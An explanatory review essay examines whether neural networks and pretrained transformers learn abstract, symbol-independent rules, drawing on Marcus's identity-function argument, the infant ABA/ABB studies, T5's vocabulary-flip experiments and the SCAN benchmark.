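# Do pretrained sequence models learn abstract rules that carry over to new symbols?

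## What it means to learn a rule and not a list of cases

A program that returns *a* when it receives *a*, and *b* when it receives *b*, could contain a list of those two cases or a single instruction to return any input unchanged. Both produce the same output for *a* and *b*. If the input is *c*, the instruction still produces *c*, but the list has no entry for it.

Neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, learn from examples, and their builders cannot choose whether a network learns a rule or a list of cases. A network that correctly copies strings of letters, or spots repetitions in them, may have learned the general rule or something much closer to a list. Researchers usually try to find out which by training the network on some symbols and testing it on others.

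The a-and-b example comes from *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan, 2022), which calls a rule abstract if it refers to no specific input. By that definition, "map any input to itself" is an abstract rule even inside a system that can read only a and b, where no test of the system's behaviour could distinguish it from a list of the two cases. The definition concerns what is inside the system, but the tests mostly measure its outputs.

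An abstract rule needs a placeholder, or variable. The rule "map any input to itself" can be written f(x) = x, and to apply it a system has to link x to each new symbol that arrives. This linking is called variable binding. A computer does it with memory addresses, copying the contents of one address to another whatever those contents are. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*, compares this operation to pouring one bucket into another, which works the same way however full the bucket is. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve and 3 with Cain doesn't use variable binding, since someone has to enter every pair. English speakers seem to use variable binding for at least some of their grammar. They can add "-ing" to any verb stem, including "outgorbachev", which Marcus made up for what Yeltsin might have done to Gorbachev.

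### How a language model handles symbols

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose multipliers, called weights, start out random. An algorithm trains the network, without anyone writing rules into it, by running examples through it and nudging each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be letters, words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, so the model usually reads a made-up word as a sequence of familiar tokens.

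Each token has an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it on input. The model computes with these vectors, not with the tokens themselves, and training tends to move the vectors of tokens with similar uses close together. To produce output, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by comparing its final vector with a vector for that token called the unembedding. Many models use the same vector as a token's embedding and unembedding.

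Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built around attention. For each position in a text, attention computes how well the vector there matches the vectors at other positions, then mixes in information from those positions in proportion to the match. Because attention compares vectors, it may let the model detect that two positions hold the same token, whichever token that is.

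Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict missing or upcoming tokens in a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning changes the weights further by training on a smaller set of examples of one task. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user puts an instruction or a few worked examples into the input, and the model continues the text.

### From systematicity to the identity function

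In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn, a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, raised the question of rules with the connectionists, who hoped to explain the mind with networks of simple connected units. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is an example of systematicity, which means that some abilities reliably come with others. A classical machine of the kind that Turing and von Neumann described stores structured expressions and operates on them, so it can produce the second sentence by keeping the pattern of the first and exchanging the names. Connectionist networks don't store or retrieve such expressions. According to a summary by Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that systematicity requires an architecture that encodes symbolic rules, which simple networks lack. Researchers still haven't reached a consensus on this.

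Both names in that example are familiar, and only their places change. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, applied the argument to new symbols. A person who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum". Marcus argued that the networks popular at the time could not learn to extend a universal relationship like this one outside their "training space". Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, explain the term with items made of three on-off features. Suppose the training items are [1, 1, 1], [1, 0, 0] and [1, 0, 1]. The item [1, 1, 0] is new but lies inside the training space, because each of its values has already occurred in that position. The item [0, 1, 0] lies outside, because the first feature was never 0 in training.

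Marcus's best-known case uses the identity function, f(x) = x, with four-digit binary numbers. The training examples pair 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each with itself. When Marcus asked people what 1111 should give, they answered 1111. But 1110 fits the examples just as well, since every output ended in 0, and some networks produce 1110.

This happens because each output unit has its own incoming weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them only in response to that unit's own errors. The rightmost output unit's target was always 0, so it learned to stay at 0, and training the other three output units to copy their columns did not change its weights. The rightmost input unit was also always 0, so it passed nothing forward and its outgoing weights stayed at their random starting values.

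Identity suits Marcus's purpose because every new input requires a new output, which a learner cannot supply from memory. Deciding whether a number is odd or even has only two possible answers, and Marcus leaves such cases open because it is harder to be certain what mechanism produced the answer. In language-model terms, copying is a sequence-to-sequence task, whose answer is itself a string, while odd-or-even is a classification task, whose answer is a label.

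Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules. One input unit joined to one output unit by a weight of 1 computes f(x) = x for every number. A network this simple can compute only straight-line functions, so it could never learn the arbitrary pairings in a telephone directory. A network that spreads each variable over many units can also represent identity, if each input unit is joined to its own output unit in the same way. Training need not produce these connections, but when it does, Marcus counts the network as implementing an algebraic rule. On his view, then, a network that answered 1111 this way would be evidence for rules. The remaining dispute is whether a network can generalise this freely without anything that deserves to be called a variable.

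### The infant experiments and the replies of 1999

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could do what the networks could not. For two minutes, one group of infants listened to three-syllable sequences with an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and another group listened to sequences with an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". Both groups then heard sequences of entirely new syllables, some in each pattern ("wo fe wo", "wo fe fe"), while the experimenters timed how long each infant looked towards the source of the sound. Looking longer when the pattern was unfamiliar would mean the infant had noticed a difference.

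In the first experiment, 15 of the 16 infants looked longer at the pattern they had not been trained on, by 40% on average. The standardised effect size (Hedges' g) was 1.13, which is very large for infant research. The team then found that the consonants also followed a pattern of voiced and unvoiced sounds, which the infants might have learned instead. A second experiment removed that cue, and again 15 of 16 infants looked longer at the untrained pattern (g = 0.76). The third compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, so infants could not distinguish them just by detecting one. All 16 infants told them apart (g = 1.19).

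None of the test syllables had occurred in training, so a learner that tracked only which syllables tend to follow which would have had no information about them. Marcus and colleagues also trained a simple recurrent network, designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its previous internal state forward. The network learned to predict the training syllables but failed on the new ones. Marcus and colleagues proposed that infants store the three syllables in variables X, Y and Z and learn a relation between them, such as "X equals Z".

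Connectionists responded within months. McClelland and Plaut wrote that the findings did not "really cut any ice at all" on whether infants learn abstract rules, because statistical learning could account for them in several ways. Others built networks that seemed to reproduce the result, and Alhama and Zuidema review each one, along with Marcus's replies.

Michiro Negishi kept the recurrent network but replaced the binary code for syllables with real numbers for vowel height and place of articulation. The network then made larger prediction errors on inconsistent sequences, matching the infants' longer looking times. Marcus objected that a unit that can take any value is already a register, that is, a variable. Alhama and Zuidema are not persuaded, because the network's hidden layer distorts the value and so cannot copy it directly.

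Seidenberg and Elman first trained their network on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable matched the one before, then trained it to sort ABA from ABB sequences. On new syllables, its output was close to 0 for ABA (0.004 and 0.008) and much higher for ABB (0.853 and 0.622). Marcus pointed out that the training signal itself followed the rule "if X equals Y then 1, else 0". Seidenberg and Elman replied that an external signal does not put a rule inside the network, and Alhama and Zuidema agree. Seidenberg and Elman's comparison with infants is weaker, because the infants heard only one of the two patterns and got no feedback.

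Altmann and Dienes let the network keep learning during the test. It had separate input and output units for the new syllables, and they froze one set of weights from the first phase to preserve whatever pattern those weights held. The network's predictions were closer to the right answer for consistent sequences than for inconsistent ones. But when Marcus looked at which single syllable the network predicted most strongly, that syllable sometimes fit one grammar and sometimes the other.

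A year later, Dominey and Ramus found that a plain recurrent network did not behave like the infants, but a modified version did. The modified version had a memory for the last five syllables and a component that checked whether the current syllable matched any of them. The plain network lacked this ability to compare syllables, and the modellers added it by hand.

Alhama and Zuidema's main criticism applies to nearly all of this work. Most of the models only had to respond differently to the two patterns, and hardly any had to produce the correct third syllable. The infants didn't have to produce it either. A difference in looking time or average error could come from an abstract rule, but it could also come from something much simpler. Still, the fixes from 1999 all have counterparts in a present-day transformer. Overlapping codes for different symbols correspond to embeddings, a long stretch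 of earlier experience to pretraining, further learning on the new task to fine-tuning, and a mechanism for comparing one position with another to attention. The failure of a small recurrent network with none of these features is therefore weak evidence about transformers.

The infant result has also been hard to replicate. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories and analysed the data from 650 of them. Looking times for consistent and inconsistent sequences did not differ, and the statistical comparison favoured no effect by a factor of about 30. Analysed separately, 30 of the 31 samples showed no effect. The laboratories used newly recorded syllables, which might have mattered, but a separate study of 96 Dutch infants with the original recordings also failed to find the effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 91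 studies had estimated the average effect at 0.25, much smaller than the 1999 experiments reported.

Seven-month-olds are therefore a poor standard for judging neural networks. The argument about networks doesn't depend on infants, though, because adults readily fill in 1111, and the network's rightmost output unit stays at 0 regardless of what infants can do.

### Three kinds of new symbol

Critics still raise the old objection to neural networks. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* lists language models' supposed inability to encode abstract symbolic structure among the most prominent arguments against treating them as models of human understanding. Researchers who test the objection all use "new" symbols, but they mean at least three different things by "new".

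A held-out symbol is a token that the model met in pretraining but not in the task training. For instance, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a pretrained transformer from Google, to copy strings made from one set of letters and tested it on strings made from another. T5 had seen the test letters many times in pretraining but had never had to copy them during fine-tuning.

A role-shifted symbol is a token that appears in only one role or context during training and in another at test. The usual example comes from SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) describes one of SCAN's tests as requiring a network to combine words that it learned in isolation. The network trains on "jump" only as a one-word command and must then translate longer commands that contain it.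 Of the three, this is the closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's John and Mary example.

An untrained symbol is one that appeared in no training text. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learns to label AA and BB as +1 and AB and BA as −1, then has to label CC and CD without having encountered C or D. Marcus's fourth digit also counts as an untrained symbol, since the value 1 never occurred in that position.

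A result for one kind of symbol does not show how a model will do on the others, because their embeddings differ before task training begins. Pretraining has already shaped the embedding of a held-out letter and may well have put it near those of the letters in the task training. A network that has learned how to treat a and b can then treat c in much the same way simply because the vectors are alike. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues identify this kind of similarity as the most obvious way for a model to imitate an abstract rule without having one. An untrained symbol's embedding lacks this learned similarity because it still holds the random numbers it started with, so success on held-out letters does not guarantee success on untrained symbols.

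A role-shifted symbol has a trained embedding, but the network has seen the symbol in only one role. In training, for example, "jump" always appeared alone. If the network then mishandles a longer command containing "jump", it may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but have also reasonably inferred from the training data that "jump" is an exception. A letter that is merely absent from the task training gives the network no reason to infer an exception. A model could therefore fail with "jump" and still do well on held-out letters.

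Whether a model can handle an untrained symbol also depends on the task. To label CC as a matching pair, the network only has to detect that two vectors are the same. To copy C, it must give C the highest score in the whole vocabulary, even though C was never the right answer in training and every example tended to push its score down. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers trained on enough varied data learn to label strings of untrained symbols, which older, fully connected networks fail to do, but that large transformers fail to copy even one such symbol.

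## T5 trained on one set of letters and tested on another

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on tasks with short strings of letters, then tested it on the same tasks with the letters changed. When the test letters had not appeared in fine-tuning, T5 got nearly everything right. In other tests, every letter had appeared in fine-tuning, but each had always come with the same kind of answer. In those tests, T5's answers mostly followed the letters instead of the rule, except in the one task that required it to write out a string.

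### Four tasks

T5 takes in text and produces text for every task, so it writes out even a yes-or-no answer as a short piece of text. The researchers used t5-base, which has 220 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They built their strings from single lowercase letters to minimize the influence of T5's knowledge of words.

| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copy/reverse | copy ab | ab |
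| | reverse ab | ba |
| Copy/reverse detection | ab and ab | 1 (copy) |
| | ab and ba | 0 (reversal) |
| Palindrome detection | abba | 1 |
| | abaa | 0 |
| Repetition detection | aba | 1 |
| | abc | 0 |

Copy/reverse is a sequence-to-sequence task, and the word at the start of the input names the operation. The other three are classification tasks. In copy/reverse detection, T5 receives two strings with a separator between them and labels the second as a copy or a reversal of the first. The researchers removed palindromes from both copy/reverse tasks because a palindrome's copy and reversal are identical. In repetition detection, the answer is 1 if any letter occurs more than once, however far apart the occurrences are.

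The researchers used two sets of ten letters, a to j and k to t, and strings of up to ten letters. Each fine-tuning run had 10,000 examples, half from each class. T5 trained on 8,000 of them for 20 epochs (full passes through the training data). The researchers used the other 2,000 to choose the best version of the model during training, then tested that version on 10,000 further strings.

### How the vocabulary flip works

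In the zero-shot setting, T5 is fine-tuned on strings made from the letters a to j and tested on strings made from the held-out letters k to t. "Zero-shot" here means that fine-tuning included no examples with the test letters.

In the vocabulary flip, T5 trains on all twenty letters, but each class of examples uses its own ten. The test swaps the two sets, so every letter becomes a role-shifted symbol. In palindrome detection, for instance, k might occur only in non-palindromes during training and only in palindromes at test.

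Suppose the training examples for palindrome detection include these four:

- abba → 1
- cddc → 1
- klmn → 0
- prst → 0

A model can get all four right by comparing the first letter with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. It can also get them right by looking at any single letter and answering 1 if it is from a to j and 0 if it is from k to t.

The test includes kllk, a palindrome, and abcd, which isn't one. A model that compares the letters labels them 1 and 0, both correct, while a model that looks at a single letter labels them 0 and 1, both wrong. A model that relies on letter identity will get every other test string wrong too, because the flip reversed the link between letters and labels. It scores 0%, whereas random guessing scores about 50%, so a score near zero is strong evidence that the model learned the original link and used it.

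The same reasoning applies to copy/reverse. If T5 has copied only strings of letters from a to j and reversed only strings of letters from k to t, the test input "copy klm" combines the copy prefix with letters that T5 has only reversed. A model that follows the prefix writes klm, and one that follows the letters writes mlk.

The researchers also tested how much evidence against the letter shortcut T5 would need. They added a mix ratio, MIX, the probability that a training example uses the other class's letters and so breaks the link between letters and class. Of the 8,000 training examples, none do this at a MIX of 0%, about 80 do at 1%, and about 800 do at 10%. In the test strings, the two classes' letters are always fully swapped.

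### What T5 scored

The table gives T5's accuracy on the test strings, separately for each class.

| Task | Class | Zero-shot | Flip, MIX 0% | Flip, MIX 1% | Flip, MIX 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy/reverse | copy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | reverse | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copy/reverse detection | copy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | reverse | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Palindrome detection | palindrome | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
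| | non-palindrome | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Repetition detection | repetition | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | no repetition | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

T5 fitted its training data well in every setting, with accuracies between 0.91 and 1.00, so a failure to train doesn't explain the low test scores. At a MIX of 0%, it scored between 0.00 and 0.10 on the three classification tasks, as expected of a model that classifies by the letters. On copy/reverse, it followed the prefix about three times in four. Around 80 counterexamples were enough to correct copy/reverse detection. Palindrome detection needed about 800, and repetition detection was still far below chance with that many.

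An earlier poster on the same experiments, *Can Transformers learn symbolic rules?* (Gröndahl and Guo, 2022), reports a test score of 0.99 for palindromes at a MIX of 10%, while the paper reports 0.90. The other test scores match, and the difference doesn't affect the pattern.

T5's zero-shot scores are high, but it may not have carried over the full rule in every task. Its two lowest scores are 0.88 for reversals and 0.90 for non-palindromes, and in both tasks it made no errors on the opposite class. A model that checked only one pair of letters would produce much the same pattern. If it classified a string as a palindrome whenever the first and last letters matched, it would accept every true palindrome. It would also wrongly accept a little under one in ten of the other strings, if those were random, because two letters drawn from a set of ten match one time in ten. Similarly, a model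 that compared only the first letters of the two strings in copy/reverse detection would recognise every copy and miss a little under one reversal in ten. T5 did better than this on the letters it had trained on (0.98 for non-palindromes and 1.00 for reversals), so it must have used more than one pair there. The additional comparisons may have transferred less well to the new letters. Checking one pair of positions would still count as an abstract rule, since it works for any letters, but it isn't the rule that the task requires.

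Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues are cautious about the zero-shot success for a different reason. They suggest that a network could detect identical letters without anything they would call a symbolic rule. If one letter has the embedding (0, 1) and another has (1, 0), comparing either letter with itself, component by component, involves the same two comparisons, 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, in a different order. A network that had learned from one letter that these matches indicate a repeat could then recognise a repeat of the other. They present this as a hypothesis and doubt that test scores alone could ever rule it out.

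### Input and output as an external memory

Performance on the classification tasks collapsed at a MIX of 0%, but performance on copy/reverse did not. To explain the difference, Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that T5 could act as the processor in a classical computer, which reads from and writes to a separate memory. The input and output texts would serve as that memory.

Given the input "copy klm", T5 first attends to the position of the first letter and outputs the letter there, k. It then moves along one position at a time, outputting l and then m. For "reverse klm", it starts at the last letter and moves backward. The choice of position does not depend on which letter is there. On this account, the position is an address and the letter is its content, which attention reads and the output step writes.

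Only the choice of position is abstract in this sense. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe the step from finding k to writing k as a one-to-one mapping that the model learns separately for each token. They think T5 acquired most of this ability in pretraining, since in the zero-shot setting it could copy the letters k through t without having been fine-tuned on them.

A classification task gives the model only one output step, so it can't work through the string by reading one position, writing something down and moving to the next. It has to make and combine all its comparisons internally. The researchers conclude that a transformer can be part of a symbolic system without being one itself, and that its ability to follow abstract rules will depend on how many steps it can take and what it can read at each step.

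The account explains well how T5 can copy a string of flipped letters, but the flip mainly tests whether T5 copies the string or reverses it. By the end of training, T5 has been trained to output all twenty letters, ten while copying and ten while reversing. Given "copy klm", it has to select one of two operations it has already learned, and an external memory would help equally with either.

The prefix suggests a simpler explanation, which the researchers don't propose. In copy/reverse, the input contains a word that names the correct operation. T5's earlier training included tasks that begin with phrases such as "translate English to German", so it was probably already inclined to follow an instruction at the start of the input. The classification tasks have no such word, and apart from the rule itself, only the choice of letters predicts the label. Comparing the two types of task therefore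 changes both the number of output steps and whether the input contains an easy cue that remains correct after the flip.

The letter shortcut also solves more of one task than the other. In palindrome detection, a model can label every training string correctly from its letters alone, and once it does, training has almost no errors left to correct. In copy/reverse, the letters can only indicate which operation to use, and the model still has to learn both operations to produce the right string. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) makes a related argument about image and text classifiers. It finds that generative classifiers, which learn to model the whole input, perform better than ordinary ones when a shortcut stops working. Copying a string is a different kind of training, but it also forces a model to deal with the entire input.

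T5's other scores fit the prefix explanation better than the memory explanation. With a single output step, T5 scored at least 0.88 on all three classification tasks in the zero-shot setting, where the letters did not predict the label. It also scored 0.94 and 1.00 on copy/reverse detection in the flip after about 80 counterexamples. One output step was evidently enough for T5 to make comparisons that carried over to other letters, as long as the letters did not perfectly predict the label. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) adds evidence from a transformer with 37.8 million weights, trained from scratch to find the number that a variable in a program stands for. It was over 99.9% accurate on held-out programs and had to follow the links from variable to number internally, but the test did not use new symbols.

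T5's errors on copy/reverse could help decide between the explanations. If T5 wrote a perfect reversal when asked for a copy, it had followed the letters instead of the prefix, whereas garbled strings would mean it had trouble reading and writing the letters. A stronger test would remove the prefix and let the string determine the operation, for example by having T5 copy strings that contain a repeated letter and reverse the rest. T5 would still have many output steps but would lose the easy cue that stays the same after the flip. It should still choose correctly most of the time if the number of steps explains its performance, but its score should drop towards zero if the prefix does.

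### The withdrawn experiments with BERT and RoBERTa

The first version of the paper, *Do Transformers use variable binding?* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2022), tested different models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are pretrained transformers older than today's large language models. The experiments used two vocabularies of 15 tokens each and 20,000 training examples. The results split by task type in the same way, but more sharply. Both models copied and reversed flipped strings with perfect accuracy at every MIX ratio, including 0%. On the classification tasks, they scored between 0.00 and 0.05 at a MIX of 0%.

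This version included a control with a MIX of 50%, at which the letters no longer predict the class. Both models then did well on repetition detection (0.99 for BERT and 0.87 for RoBERTa) and on judging whether two strings were identical (0.97 and 0.98). Neither learned to tell copies from reversals, and both gave the same answer every time.

Gröndahl withdrew the paper in March 2022, less than a month after posting it, because an error in the experiment code meant the experiments had to be redone. The 2023 version reports results for T5 instead. The BERT and RoBERTa scores are therefore poor evidence, and one of them is hard to reconcile with the later finding that T5 distinguished copies from reversals almost perfectly. Even if the code had been correct, the scores wouldn't settle the argument about the prefix, because the copying task had a prefix in the withdrawn version too.

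### Why repetition was the hardest

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the trouble with repetition to the positions a model has to compare. To check for a palindrome, it compares fixed pairs, the first letter with the last and so on inwards, which makes five pairs in a string of ten letters. To tell a copy from a reversal, it compares letters at matching positions in the two strings. A repeated letter can be anywhere, so any of the 45 pairs in a ten-letter string might match. Attention can learn to look at a fixed position fairly easily, but repetition can't be found that way. In their poster, Gröndahl and Guo say that the task requires existential quantification, a check that at least one matching pair exists somewhere, and that it allows no simple heuristics.

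This fits the order in which the tasks recovered, though not every detail. Palindrome detection and copy/reverse detection both compare fixed positions, yet at a MIX of 1% T5 scored 0.02 to 0.09 on palindromes and 0.94 to 1.00 on copies and reversals. The researchers say they can't explain the gap. Repeated sequences are far more common than mirrored ones in ordinary text, so pretraining may have made copies easier to spot, but this is a guess.

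T5's zero-shot scores on the same task make it hard to accept their claim that the failure is also a sign that something prevents the model from internalising truly abstract rules. When T5 trained on a to j in both classes, it detected repetitions in strings of k to t with 96% accuracy and made virtually no errors on strings without any, so it wasn't relying on which letters had gone with which label. It had difficulty only when an easier cue was available.

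In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation of this kind. They propose that a model's choice between two cues depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how many training examples contradict the easier one. In their simplest experiment, a recurrent network labelled sequences of ten numbers. The true rule varied, but every training sequence that followed it also contained a 2. They then added training sequences that contained a 2 but broke the rule.

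They measured how hard a cue was to extract by calculating how many bits it would take to send the correct labels to someone training the same network on the labels as they arrived. A cue that the network learns quickly needs few bits. Detecting the 2, which was the shortcut, took about 400 bits, and detecting whether the first number equalled the last took nearly 400,000. When the true rule was that the sequence contains a 1, which is as easy to detect as the shortcut, the network stopped making errors with only 0.1% of the training sequences as counterexamples. When the true rule was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples.

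That network had no pretraining and may have been unable to compare distant items. But Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship when they fine-tuned pretrained models, including T5, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards, with shortcuts as simple as a hash sign at the start of a text.

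In the flip, the shortcut depends on a single letter, while the true rule requires T5 to compare several. The more comparisons the rule requires, the more counterexamples T5 should need before it stops using the shortcut. This explains the results only after the fact, because nobody measured how easily T5 extracts each of the four rules.

T5's training scores suggest that it learned little from the counterexamples in repetition detection. At a MIX of 10%, a model that went purely by the letters would get 90% of its training examples right. T5 got 93% right for strings with a repetition and 91% for strings without. A model would get these scores if it classified nearly every ordinary example correctly but did only as well on the counterexamples as T5 did on the test strings, where it got 30% right for strings with a repetition and 10% for strings without. After 20 epochs, T5 still hadn't memorised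 most of the counterexamples, of which there were about 800.

T5 might have learned them with more training. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) describes a toy problem in which a shortcut gives the right answer except in a small fraction of cases. The models stay at exactly the shortcut's accuracy for a long time before they find the full solution, and they stay there longer when the exceptions are rarer. A linear model can solve the problem, so the delay doesn't come from a lack of capacity. T5's 91% and 93% look very much like the same plateau, though only a longer run could confirm it.

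### A preference and not an incapacity

At a MIX of 0%, the rule and the letter shortcut fit T5's training data equally well. They also fit the 2,000 examples that the researchers used to choose the best version of the model equally well. A person who saw only palindromes made from a to j and non-palindromes made from k to t might well sort new strings by their letters too. T5's failure in this setting shows that it tends to learn the shortcut when either solution would work, but not that it is unable to learn the rule.

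In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built this distinction into their experiments with RoBERTa. In one of their tasks, every training sentence with the label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" before "a". The test sentences separated the two cues, so a model's answers showed which one it was using. Beforehand, they gave each model a control task with only one cue and dropped models that couldn't learn it. In the T5 study, the zero-shot setting serves as this control, and T5 passed it in all four tasks.

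Warstadt and colleagues also pretrained twelve models on between one million and one billion words of text. They used counterexamples in the same way as MIX, at rates between 0.1% and 1%. Even the models with little pretraining could usually detect the grammatical features, but preferred surface cues such as word order. The publicly available RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, often preferred the grammatical cue and needed few or no counterexamples to adopt it reliably. If pretraining can change a preference this much, T5's scores in the flip may reflect its training history more than any permanent property of transformers. A model with a different history might prefer the rule from the start.

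No one seems to have repeated the vocabulary flip with a larger or newer model. The closest experiments, from 2026, reverse the roles of symbols between training and test. The original results come from a single model, tiny by today's standards, and one division of twenty letters into two sets. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues call for tests with other transformers, real words and more than two classes.

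T5 had also seen all twenty letters in pretraining, which particularly affects the comparison between task types. T5 generalised better when it had to write a string than when it had to label one. With untrained symbols, copying is harder than labelling, as *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026), a theory of classification with such symbols, also notes. The two findings are compatible because T5 already knew how to write every letter in the experiment.

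## The SCAN benchmark: using a new verb after seeing it alone

T5 had seen every test letter in pretraining, before it was tested on the vocabulary flip, but networks trained from scratch have no such background. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested such networks on SCAN, where "jump" appears in training only as a one-word command. They noted that a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Their recurrent networks failed the test almost completely. Other researchers later got ordinary networks to nearly 100% accuracy by changing only the training data.

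### Commands and actions

SCAN is a sequence-to-sequence task in which a model translates commands in simplified English into sequences drawn from a set of six actions. A small grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct output.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
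| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| jump and walk | JUMP WALK |
| jump after walk | WALK JUMP |

"Walk", "run" and "look" work the same way as "jump". "Turn" has no action of its own and always needs a direction, so "turn left" gives only LTURN.

In "jump twice", "jump" gives JUMP, and "twice" repeats the output of whatever comes before it, which gives JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni write this rule as translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x). The rule isn't specific to any verb, so a learner that has it needs to know only the action for "jump" to translate "jump twice".

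### The splits and the recurrent networks' scores

A split is a way of dividing the commands between training and test. In the add-jump split, the training set contains the roughly 13,200 commands without "jump", plus the single command "jump". The test set contains the other 7,706 commands, which combine "jump" with other words. The training set therefore includes "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but not "jump twice" or "walk and jump". The action JUMP also never appears in a training output with more than one action, so both the word and the action are role-shifted symbols.

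Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs, which have gates that help them keep information over longer sequences. Each network trained on 100,000 examples, drawn with repetition. In the two splits that isolate a command, that command made up about a tenth of the training examples. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right.

| Split | What the test contains | Best accuracy |
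|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of all commands | 99.8% |
| Length | The 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Turn left | Longer commands with "turn left", after training on it alone | 90.3% |
| Add-jump | Longer commands with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. The length split requires longer outputs but introduces no new symbols or roles. Giving the best network the correct output length raised its score on this split from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only some of its errors.

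The network scores 90.3% when the command shown only in isolation is "turn left", but 1.2% when it is "jump". Lake and Baroni attribute the gap to the training outputs. The action LTURN also appears in the output of "walk left" and many other training commands, so the network gets plenty of practice producing it among other actions, but no such practice with JUMP.

*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the data. The word still appeared only by itself in training, but a transformer now translated the longer commands almost perfectly. A network can evidently use a word in new roles after seeing it in one, as long as other commands have trained it to output the corresponding action. This resembles the contrast between labelling and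 copying untrained symbols, where the output is also the harder part. However, the change may also have helped by giving "jump" and "walk" the same output, which could lead the network to treat them as the same kind of word.

The original task does much less to make a network represent "jump" like the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared the vectors that one of their networks computed for different commands, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The closest command to "run" was "look", with a similarity of 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

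### How much evidence about "jump" a network needs

Lake and Baroni conceded that their test might be "too opaque for a computational model", which might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining longer "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. They concluded that a shortage of evidence was not the main reason for the failure, since accuracy was still so low with eight examples.

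That conclusion depended partly on their networks. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with recurrent networks that had attention, and used separate validation examples to decide when to stop training. One of these networks, a GRU, scored 12.5% on the original add-jump split. Its score rose to 58.2% when the training data included one longer command with "jump", 88.0% with eight and 99.6% with 32.

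Seeing a new verb in one example isn't always enough for a network to use it in other commands. When Patel and colleagues replaced the plain command "jump" with a single longer one, such as "jump twice", their networks still scored close to zero. The experiments differ in several respects, including whether the plain command remained in the training set, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

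### Familiar words in new combinations

The add-jump split requires the network both to form a useful embedding for a word it has barely seen and to apply known rules to that word. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, thought the difficulty of forming the embedding was the more likely cause of the failure, so they designed splits in which every test word appears in many training commands and only certain combinations are missing. They used the LSTM that had done best overall in the original experiments.

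| Missing from training | Accuracy on the missing commands |
|---|---|
| "Around right" with "jump" only | 98.43% |
| "Opposite right" with every verb | 47.62% |
| Plain "right" with every verb | 23.49% |
| "Around right" with every verb | 2.46% |

In the last condition, the network was trained on "walk right", "walk around left" and "walk opposite right", but couldn't carry out "walk around right". When given one longer command, it turned left at one of the four turns and right at the others.

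After Loula and colleagues added the commands containing "look around right" to the training data, the network applied "around right" to "jump" almost perfectly. With only 64 of these commands, its accuracy was already about 70%. The researchers took the gradual improvement as a sign that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases, since a learner that had found the rule should improve all at once.

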